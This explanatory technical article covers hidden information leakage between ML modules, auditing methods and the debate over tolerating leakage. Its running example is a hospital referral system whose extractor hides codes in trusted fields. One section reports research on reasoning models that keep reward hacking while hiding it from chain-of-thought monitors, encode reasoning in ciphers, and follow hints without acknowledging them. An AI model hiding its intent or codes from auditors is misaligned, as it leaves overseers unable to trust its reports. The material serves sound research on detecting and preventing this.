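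The subtraction can also hide a surplus, because lost information can offset added information. To prevent this, the second predictor should read the true fields as well as the record, so that the record can only add to what it knows. Auditors can also replace accuracy with log loss, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability a predictor gave to the correct queue. On new letters, a predictor's expected log loss equals the true uncertainty about the queue plus an excess for its own imperfection. With e₁ for the excess of the predictor that reads only the true fields, and e₂ for that of the predictor that reads both, the difference is

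[H(Y|S) + e₁] − [H(Y|M,S) + e₂] = I(M;Y|S) + e₁ − e₂

The result equals the surplus information only if the two predictors fall short by the same amount.

Mistakes in the true fields also distort the audit. If the extractor labels urgency more accurately than the nurses do, its records will predict the queue better than theirs, and the audit will count the extra accuracy as surplus. Nurses can't supply a true value for the confidence field, because the specification defines it as the extractor's own estimate. If auditors omit confidence from the true fields but keep it in the records, a correctly reported low confidence for a fax will count as surplus. They can instead leave it out of both and test its calibration separately.

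Kalampalikis and colleagues make an exception for models with a declared side channel, which may legitimately predict the label better than the concepts alone. Similarly, if the hospital adds a field for the referring practice, the practice belongs among the true fields.

The number of letters matters too. If the hospital tested each predictor on a separate set of 100 letters, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 1,000 letters in each set, the margin would be about 3 points.

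### Leakage scores for individual fields

A single surplus figure does not show which field carries the extra information. Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score for each concept i:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted concept, cᵢ the true one and y the label. If the label is one of four equally common queues, H(y) is 2 bits. If the true urgency carries 0.6 bits about the queue and the reported urgency carries 0.9, the score is 0.3/2, or 0.15. The model's score is the average over all concepts.

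They add a score for extra information that concepts carry about one another:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ;ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ;cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In the referral system, this score would rise if the confidence began to depend on the body system more than it should. The researchers estimate these quantities from the distances between neighbouring data points, so they don't have to train a new predictor for every test.

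The researchers compared the scores with how much accuracy a model lost when its second part received the true concepts. Across eight datasets, the correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for the concepts-task score and from 0.41 to 0.86 for the other score. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, uses small neural networks trained to predict each true concept from every learned one. Its correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. It also varied a lot when they repeated it on the same model, and it indicated leakage in models that had none by construction.

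Debole and colleagues use predictors again, but start with the fields that should be least useful. They rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the label, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to the number of concepts k, they train one linear classifier on the first ℓ predicted concepts and another on the true values of the same concepts. The difference in F1 score is gap_ℓ, and the overall score is

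LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0)

The constant Z scales the maximum to 1. If a classifier does well with only the least relevant concepts, that is strong evidence that those concepts carry other information. In the referral system, this test would reveal a note field that predicted the queue even without its clinical content.

All these scores can miss a code that spans two fields. Suppose the extractor signals the clinic when the urgency and the last digit of the confidence are both odd or both even, and the routine list otherwise. Neither field alone predicts the queue or the other field, so both of Parisini and colleagues' scores can be zero. A linear classifier cannot decode the signal either. The audit needs at least one flexible predictor that takes the whole record as input.

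### Swapping in a message from another case

A surplus in the records does not prove that the router uses it. The router sees only the record, so two letters with the same specified content should have interchangeable records. Auditors can test this directly:

1. Group the held-out letters by their true fields.
2. Within each group, shuffle the records so that each letter gets one written for another letter.
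3. Run the router on the shuffled records and compare its accuracy with the original result.
4. Repeat the test, shuffling one field at a time.

After records are shuffled within a group, each one is connected to its new letter's queue only through the specified content that the group shares. The shuffle therefore removes the surplus and leaves the records otherwise unchanged. If the router's accuracy falls from 91% to 80%, the router was relying on content that the specification does not assign, and step 4 shows where that content was. Few letters will share every fact in a free-text note, so the auditors would have to use looser groups for the note.

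Deleting messages or setting them to zero would be simpler, but performance may then fall even if the messages contained nothing useful, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019, *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*).

Lowe and colleagues separate two properties. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend on what it observes or does. Another agent shows positive listening if the messages change its behaviour. Most of the measures they found in earlier work on trained agents tested only the former. One was speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

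SC = Σ p(a,m) log [p(a,m) / (p(a)p(m))]

They trained pairs of agents on simple games in which each agent chose one of 2, 4 or 8 actions, and a payoff table set both agents' rewards. Both agents saw the payoffs, which changed at random every round, and they could exchange messages without penalty before acting. In one example, an agent clearly learned to announce its next move, which looked like communication.

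To test whether messages affected the other agent's actions, the researchers held the game fixed and varied only the message that agent received. They calculated the mutual information between the message and the agent's action within each game, and averaged the results. They call this the causal influence of communication. In 89.3% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, it was within 2% of the value it takes when messages have no effect.

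The agents also appeared to signal when nobody could receive their messages. The table gives speaker consistency under four conditions.

| Condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

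This happened because each network used the same internal layers to choose an action and to write a message. Those layers had learned to separate situations by the best action, so messages computed from them tended to reflect that action, even with random output weights. The other agent gained little from the message because it could predict the move almost as well from the payoffs.

An extractor could produce a surplus in the same way, since one network usually fills in all the fields. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) concludes that a receiver may ignore even a very informative message. The hospital should still remove a surplus that the router ignores, because the next router trained could learn to read it. The fax example has the reverse problem, because the router reacts to a pattern in a field with no surplus.

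Averaging can also hide a message's influence. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always responds correctly to an honest announcement. The right response depends on the payoffs, so over many random games each announcement precedes each action equally often, and a measure that ignores the payoffs shows no influence. Low confidence might likewise make a router more likely to choose the clinic for skin complaints and the routine list for heart complaints. Auditors would find little effect if they averaged over body systems, so they need to compare decisions within each one.

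### Replacing the receiver

To find out whether two modules share a private code, auditors can give the same messages to a receiver that never trained with the sender. For the hospital, this could be a router of similar ability trained only on records that nurses filled in. The decision-theoretic framework of Anwar and colleagues makes the comparison precise. They call the substitute reader the sentinel. For each reader, the usable information in a message Z is the improvement it brings in the reader's best expected score U on a task with answer Y, given whatever else the reader knows, X:

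I_rec = U_rec(Y|X,Z) − U_rec(Y|X)

I_sen = U_sen(Y|X,Z) − U_sen(Y|X)

The gap is Δ = I_rec − I_sen, and dividing it by I_rec gives the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel cannot get. Suppose that without a record, both routers would always name the most common queue and be right 40% of the time. With the record, the trained router (the receiver) reaches 91% and the substitute (the sentinel) reaches 80%. The gains are 51 and 40 points, so the gap is 11 points, or 22% of the trained router's gain.

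Unlike mutual information, this measure depends on who is reading. An encrypted note contains all its original information in Shannon's sense, but it is useless to anyone without the key. The measure also needs no sample of innocent messages for comparison. However, auditors must be able to intercept a message, replay it to both readers, test the resulting decisions without real consequences, and see the message's effect within the test.

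Anwar and colleagues tested this on models trained to track a series of coin flips in code. One model wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. Another could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails. A reader that could interpret none of the code words missed 92% of the benefit that the second model got from its own reasoning. A reader that could interpret only "Sun" and "Moon" missed 29%. With the first model, a reader that could interpret neither code word missed 70%. Two words were unfamiliar in both of the last two cases, so an auditor cannot predict the gap by counting unfamiliar terms.

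The size of the gap depends strongly on the choice of sentinel. With more tokens for reasoning, sentinels recovered the code words more often and the gap shrank. When Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family share tendencies that help with decoding. A much weaker sentinel can even produce a negative gap on readable text, since it can benefit more from another model's reasoning.

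The gap also depends on the task. A simple letter-substitution cipher left numbers unchanged, so a sentinel could still use the encoded text to solve mathematics problems, and the gap stayed near zero. When the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being evaluated, the gap rose sharply. Similarly, a substitute router might choose queues as well as the original but miss a code that serves some other purpose.

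A gap of zero also doesn't mean that messages follow their specification. In the loan experiment, the sentinel could use the tone of the summaries as well as the receiver could. The normalised gap for the loan decision was −1 because the sentinel started from a lower accuracy and gained about twice as much from the summary. Replacing the receiver detects private codes, while comparing predictions from true and actual content can also detect a surplus that any reader would understand.

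### Rewriting the message and measuring the loss

To test whether the router depends on a note's exact wording, auditors can freeze both modules, have an independent model reword the notes, and compare the router's accuracy before and after. They should repeat the test on notes that nurses wrote, to estimate how much accuracy falls just because rewording garbles some information. If accuracy falls by 5 points on the extractor's notes and 2 points on the nurses' notes, about 3 points of the drop may come from the extractor's choice of words.

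Anthropic's test with reworded reasoning is a more elaborate version. The company fine-tunes one copy of the original base model on the reworded text and another on the unaltered text, then compares their performance. Anwar and colleagues argue that either result is hard to interpret. The test will show no difference if the code survives the rewording or if the base model fails to learn it from a limited number of examples. It can also show a difference when there is no code, because the rewording dropped a legitimate step or made the text harder to learn from. Testing the original receiver directly avoids the problems that fine-tuning adds, but not those caused by rewording.

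### When the audit feeds the reward

These tests are most reliable if nobody has trained the sender to pass them. Suppose the hospital lowers the extractor's reward whenever an audit flags a record. The extractor can avoid the penalty by reporting urgency faithfully, or by moving its mark for the remote practice to a place the audit does not check. Moving the mark preserves the gain in queue accuracy, so training favours it if the extractor happens to find such a place.

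The best evidence on this comes from the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers. This text is only an analogue of a message between modules, because the same model writes and reads it and no specification defines what each part should mean. But developers audit it too, often for signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way they did not intend, such as tampering with a test instead of fixing a program.

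In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks while another model checked its reasoning for plans to cheat. They made the monitor's findings part of the reward. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more of it, the model still cheated often but no longer revealed its intent in its reasoning.

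Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the run, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

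These figures suggest how badly an audit can mislead once it affects the reward. If the solution features track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell by only a tenth, from 89 to 80. An auditor who counted hacking terms would have reported a large improvement even though the total number of hacks rose.

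Google examined a comparable run in which the reasoning no longer affected the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused their decline in the other one. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the additional hacking, since a model can learn more hacks during training for other reasons. The size of the effect may also differ between models. Cheng notes that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

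Pressure on the text can also be indirect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments on open models with a KL penalty, like the one that kept natural language autoencoders close to their original wording. With this penalty, a model learned to hack while its reasoning claimed to solve the problem properly. The penalty did not target hacking, but it favored text close to what the model would have written before this training, which was a description of an honest attempt. A hospital that used such a penalty on its notes might likewise get fluent, normal-looking notes that are inaccurate.

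Leaving the text out of the reward does not guarantee that it will be informative. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and rewarded them for following the hints. After ordinary training, 88% of responses followed a hint without acknowledging it. The rate at which models acknowledged hints was 8% before this training and 10% after it, so the training mainly taught them to exploit hints, not to stop mentioning them. The rate of mentions was also stable in Google's comparison run.

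Turpin and colleagues taught a model to say when a hint had influenced it, then gave it the same training. Afterward, unacknowledged hacks made up only 6% of its responses, and it acknowledged the hints' influence 94% of the time. Admitting that influence did not reduce the model's reward. The extractor could similarly be taught, before any outcome training, to state in the note when an urgency rating reflects the referring practice. The rating would still violate the specification, but the nurses would know about it.

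### Keeping an audit out of the training loop

Developers can use an audit to improve a system without making its results a reward. In a passage quoted on the blog thezvi, Google describes using its reasoning monitors' findings to strengthen its training environments so the same hacks no longer work, without using the monitors' outputs as a training signal. The hospital could likewise respond to the 13-point surplus by adding a labelled field for the referring practice or by rounding the confidence. The field would remove a reason to repurpose the record, and rounding would remove an opportunity, without rewarding the extractor for a cleaner audit.

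Some pressure remains if developers keep changing the system until it passes, or train several versions and deploy the one with the best audit result. This pressure is weaker than that from a penalty on every record. Choosing one of ten versions can give the deployed system at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about the audit, while a penalty during training gives feedback on thousands of records. But the information adds up over repeated rounds, and copying and varying the winners each time would bring back the population-based selection that Krueger and colleagues studied.

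Even a single round of choosing the extractor with the lowest measured surplus can make its audit result look better than it should. Suppose ten extractors all have a true surplus of 5 points, and the audit measures each with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. The lowest of the ten measurements will be about 1.9 points on average, although that extractor is no better than the others. Auditing the chosen extractor again on new letters would correct this.

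Testing the chosen extractor on new letters will not reveal a code that the test cannot detect, such as one that depends on two fields together. The hospital therefore needs to reserve a different kind of test as well as a fresh sample. For example, it could compare extractors by their leakage scores and keep the swap test for the version it intends to deploy. If that version fails and the developers use the result to choose another, the swap test has become part of the selection, and they will need a new one for the final check.

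## Combining the techniques, and what they cost in performance

An audit can reveal surplus information but cannot remove it, so the hospital would use it alongside the other four techniques. The table shows how far each technique blocks the routes by which an outcome metric can change what messages mean. "Weakens" means that some surplus can still pass by that route, but less than before. The schema column assumes that validation includes a truth check.

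| Route of outcome pressure | Schema and validation | Size limit | Paraphraser or noise | Stop-gradient | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from receiver to sender | weakens | weakens | weakens | closes | leaves open |
| Reward shared by both modules | weakens | weakens | weakens | leaves open | leaves open |
| Prompts rewritten to raise the final score | weakens | weakens | weakens | leaves open | leaves open |
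| Versions chosen by the final score | weakens | weakens | weakens | leaves open | leaves open |
| Receiver learning from past messages | leaves open | weakens | weakens | leaves open | leaves open |

Only one cell is marked "closes". A schema, a size limit and a paraphraser restrict what a message can carry, so they have much the same effect whichever route the pressure takes. The schema in the last row is an exception because the router finds its patterns in correct values, which pass a truth check. To close the routes in the three middle rows on the sender's side, developers have to keep the outcome metric out of the sender's reward, its prompt optimizer and the choice between its versions.

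### How the techniques affect one another

A schema leaves less text to paraphrase. In the referral record, only the note needs rewriting. If fixed options replace the note, the hospital can drop the paraphraser and avoid its overhead and occasional factual errors. Any remaining hidden code is then in the choice of values, which a paraphraser could not have changed, so the truth check matters more.

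Size limits make audits easier because auditors can try every possible message. A record with only an urgency and a body system has 5 × 12 = 60 possible values. Auditors can run the router on all 60 and list its decisions on one page, and a clinician can judge whether each is reasonable. A 200-character note has far too many possible values for this. Testing the extractor still requires a sample of real letters.

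Paraphrasing and rounding work better when the sender is not trained on the outcome. Training an extractor only on nurses' labels does not reward it for putting marks in its messages that survive paraphrasing and rounding, so these techniques only have to remove accidental patterns.

If developers train the router only on correct records and then freeze it, its training data never pairs the extractor's marks with the right queues, so it cannot learn a private code. Rewarding the extractor for queue accuracy would still be unsafe, because a sender can exploit how a frozen receiver already responds to messages, as in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues.

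An audit that developers use to choose between versions joins the optimization, so the final check needs a different test.

### A full design for the referral system

Suppose the hospital has an extractor and a router that its developers trained jointly on queue accuracy, and now rebuilds the interface.

The developers first remove the confidence field, which has more room for a code than any other typed field. The note and the borderline urgency ratings can still carry a surplus. The router also loses its only sign that a letter was unclear, and how much this lowers performance depends on the task. When Lockhart and colleagues ran their odd-or-even test with all ten digits present, rounding the two concepts to yes or no lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 59.6%. The concepts identified only the 3s and 4s, and guessing the rest would give about 60% accuracy overall, so nearly all the lost accuracy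 had come from leakage. On their artificial data where doubt itself indicated the answer, rounding reduced accuracy by almost half.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes a way for the receiver to use some of the sender's uncertainty without a confidence field. The receiver is trained on true yes-or-no concepts. For a new input, the method draws 200 complete sets of yes-or-no values from the sender's probabilities, runs the receiver on each and averages its predictions. Because the receiver never sees the probabilities themselves, it can't learn a code hidden in their decimals.

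The tests used two tasks whose concepts were complete: predicting a warning score for hospital patients from concepts such as "severe fever", and naming bird species. The best models that passed on probabilities scored 48.0% and 82.7%, while the yes-or-no models scored 46.6% and 79.5%. Part of the loss arose because the sender predicted each concept separately and could report impossible combinations, such as an animal with both fur and scales. When each prediction also took account of the earlier ones, accuracy rose to 48.5% and 81.7%. A language model that fills in a record from top to bottom already does this.

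Next, the developers replace the note with a checklist of eight findings, such as chest pain or unexplained weight loss, each marked "stated" or "not stated". This reduces the note's capacity from about 200 bits to 8, and a reviewer can check every mark against the letter. The extractor can still exploit borderline cases, such as a letter that mentions "some discomfort" in the chest. The router no longer receives any fact that isn't on the checklist, which could include a potassium result of 6.1. The hospital can limit the harm by sending the written note to clinic staff and withholding it only from the router. There are now 5 × 12 × 2⁸ = 15,360 possible records, still few enough to run them all through the router.

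The developers then train a new router on records verified by nurses. This router can still learn misleading patterns from correct records. If the remote practice mostly refers skin complaints, the router may send too many skin complaints from other practices to the two-week clinic. The router also cannot learn to correct the extractor's regular errors, such as underrating faxed letters. In the knee X-ray comparison, training the two parts independently reduced accuracy only slightly, so the main drawback may be the time nurses spend verifying records.

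After that, the developers freeze the router's weights and instructions and give it no log of past cases. This stops it from learning new patterns from the extractor's records, but also from adapting to a new clinic until nurses verify a fresh set of records.

The developers tune the extractor only on field accuracy, so that tuning does not reward it for exploiting the frozen router's habits. They use agreement with the nurses' labels to train its weights, revise its prompt and choose between versions. Its messages may still contain accidental patterns, and it may learn the nurses' own habits. If nurses tend to rate the remote practice's patients as more urgent, the extractor will copy them, and an audit based on the same nurses' labels will not detect it.

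The system also loses its shortcut for the remote practice at this step. If that practice sends 5% of the letters, queue accuracy could fall by up to 5 percentage points. Field accuracy may also count all mistakes equally, even though only some affect the patient's care. Nurses can give more weight to clinically serious mistakes, but if developers adjust those weights to raise queue accuracy, the outcome metric again influences the extractor's training.

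Finally, the hospital audits the system on letters it has not used before. The audit does not reduce accuracy, but with 1,000 letters in each set, it could miss a surplus of less than about 3 points.

### The case for tolerating leakage

The 5 points are lost because the specification has no field for the referring practice, so any measure that blocks the surplus will lower performance.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a position paper from June 2026, argues that such gaps are normal in practice because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. The paper compares two models that name bird species using only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. One, a strict model whose two parts were trained independently, was right 47.6% of the time. The other, which could also pass on 500 unlabelled values, was right 73.3% of the time and predicted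 the concepts almost as well.

The paper does not defend all leakage. It calls leakage benign under two conditions. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra values R hold whatever the input X reveals about the label Y beyond the concepts C:

I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

The other, localization, is that the information about each concept stays in the part of the message that a person overwrites when correcting that concept. To encourage both, the paper adds a term to the training loss that measures the error in the label after the true concepts replace all the predicted ones.

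Correcting the concepts of a model with a large set of extra values did almost nothing to improve its predictions unless the model was trained with this term. With the term, the leaky model did better after several corrections than the strict model did with every concept corrected. The two models also used the concepts in similar ways, sharing on average 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, and a leaky model trained without the term shared 2.0 with the strict one. The paper concludes that common measures of interpretability give no reason to prefer the strict model. Both models explain their predictions only partly, and the leaky one is more accurate.

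However, the 26-point difference overstates how much the missing concepts reduce performance. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also cut the bird concepts to 22 in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, and a simple predictor given their true values reached 84.9%. Much of a strict model's shortfall on this task therefore comes from mistakes in predicting the concepts, which a better first part could reduce without any leakage.

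The example also differs from repurposing because the 500 extra values sit beside the concepts, so a reader knows that they exist and that nobody has defined them. The extractor that wrote urgency 4 for a clinical 2 put its extra information inside a field that people trust. A separate channel is much easier to defend than a false value in a labelled field.

### When correct corrections do harm

The main objection to leakage is that it makes human corrections unreliable. Suppose a nurse sees an urgency of 4 on a letter from the remote practice, checks the letter and changes the rating to 2. The correction is right, but it erases the mark the router was using, so the patient goes on the routine list instead of to the two-week clinic.

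Experiments have produced the same effect. Havasi and colleagues trained one model jointly with a very low weight on the concepts. It named 82.1% of the birds correctly but got all the concepts right for only 0.1% of the photographs. When the researchers corrected the concepts of jointly trained models, accuracy fell quickly, and the models still made mistakes when every concept was right. Kalampalikis and colleagues saw a similar fall with pictures of clothing. Their standard concept bottleneck model scored 91.2%, although the highest accuracy possible from the true values of its eight concepts is 60.0%. Correcting the concepts lowered the model's accuracy to about that level.

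Unfamiliar inputs cause further trouble. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who wrote the June 2026 defence, had described this problem a year earlier in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025). The researchers added random noise to test images and then corrected the concepts. Once all its concepts were correct, a strict model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because the corrections replaced everything the noise had affected. A leaky model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy images, because the extra information survived the corrections and the noise had made it misleading. A new scanner or letter template at the hospital could have the same effect as the noise.

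Their remedy is to multiply each concept's extra information by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability p. Noise makes concept predictions less certain, which lowers this factor. The extra information counts fully when the prediction is certain and not at all when p is one half.

Espinosa Zarlenga also co-wrote a reply to the defence, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026). It proves that the two conditions for benign leakage do not guarantee that corrections help. Even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes, a correction can increase the error by any amount. The conditions describe where information is, but they do not restrict how the receiver responds when a person changes only one value. The receiver may have learned to combine the extra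 values with the sender's usual mistakes, so fixing a mistake gives it a combination it has not seen before.

People usually correct only a few concepts, so the researchers also measured the effect of partial correction. They built 80 sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With the defence's recommended training term, correcting all 50 reduced the average loss slightly, by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the orders, predictions were at some point worse than with no corrections, and the loss at an order's worst point was 0.0054 higher on average. Harm was more common when the concepts left out more of what the task needed.

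Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that makes predictions worse. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and the average worst increase fell to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections was about 78% under all three training methods. On this data, the harm was frequent but small, and additional training removed most of it with almost no loss of accuracy. The proof rules out a general guarantee that the harm will stay small.

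### Adding the field or declaring a channel

Developers can avoid much of this dispute by adding the missing concepts to the specification. Alternatively, they can declare a side channel, which carries the missing information in a separate set of unlabelled values that the receiver may use. The table compares the two approaches on three image tasks, using results from Kalampalikis and colleagues for clothing and from Marcou and colleagues for birds and animals. The last column gives the accuracy of a predictor that receives the true values of the short list.

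| Task and short list | Short list only | Full list | Short list and side channel | True values of short list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 of 11 concepts | 57.1% | 92.3% | 92.4% | 60.0% |
| Birds, 22 of 112 concepts | 47.9% | 69.6% | 68.2% | 84.9% |
| Animals, 9 of 85 concepts | 68.2% | 92.3% | 91.8% | 76.2% |

In all three tasks, the side channel recovered nearly all of the full list's accuracy. The clothing task needed only three more concepts, about the season in which people wear a garment. When developers can name and label what is missing, the full list is better because it gives the same accuracy and people can read every value.

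Labelled fields can still carry extra information when the model has a side channel, as Mahinpei and colleagues found with their spare field. Havasi and colleagues avoid this by training the receiver on the true concepts together with the side channel's yes-or-no values. Training for the outcome then rewards putting extra information in the side channel rather than distorting the concepts. In their tests, the side channel made up for missing concepts as effectively as leakage did, and corrections worked almost as well as in a model trained on the full list of concepts.

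They can also switch the side channel off. A small network estimates which side-channel values usually accompany a given set of concepts, and the receiver averages its predictions over those values. Accuracy then falls to what the concepts alone can support. The drawback is slower training. By their timings, the bird model with a side channel took about five hours, compared with 53 minutes for a simple model that passes on probabilities.

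A receiver may also come to depend on a side channel that it does not need. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) measure this dependence by the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same when the channel is turned off. Models trained only for accuracy used the channel heavily, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra add a penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the channel. In a model that predicts whether a face looks young, the penalty moved most of the weight to named concepts such as grey hair, and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

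The penalty works less well if the receiver is too simple to compute combinations of concepts, such as whether exactly one of two is present, because the receiver then needs the side channel to supply them.

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the model's dependence on the side channel by randomly switching it off during training. Even when it was off almost all the time, their clothing model with the short list remained about as accurate as an unrestricted network. Marcou and colleagues found that the channel's size also matters. With 500 side-channel values, correcting concepts barely changed the bird model's accuracy unless training included the term from the June 2026 defence. With 20 values, corrections helped even without that term. Their model also learns how the side channel varies with the concepts, so it can update the side-channel values when a person corrects a concept.

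The obvious first step for the referral system is to add a labelled field for the referring practice. If queue accuracy is still too low and nobody knows why, the hospital could add a yes-or-no field called "other". The developers would train only that field on the outcome, and retrain the router on verified records that include it. The extractor and the router could then develop a private code only in that field, which everyone knows is undefined and which can carry at most one bit per letter.

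The router would choose a queue twice, once with the "other" field and once without it, and a nurse would review every letter for which the choices differed. Those letters would also be the best evidence of what the field had come to mean. If most of them came from patients who live far from the hospital, the developers could replace "other" with a labelled field for travel distance.
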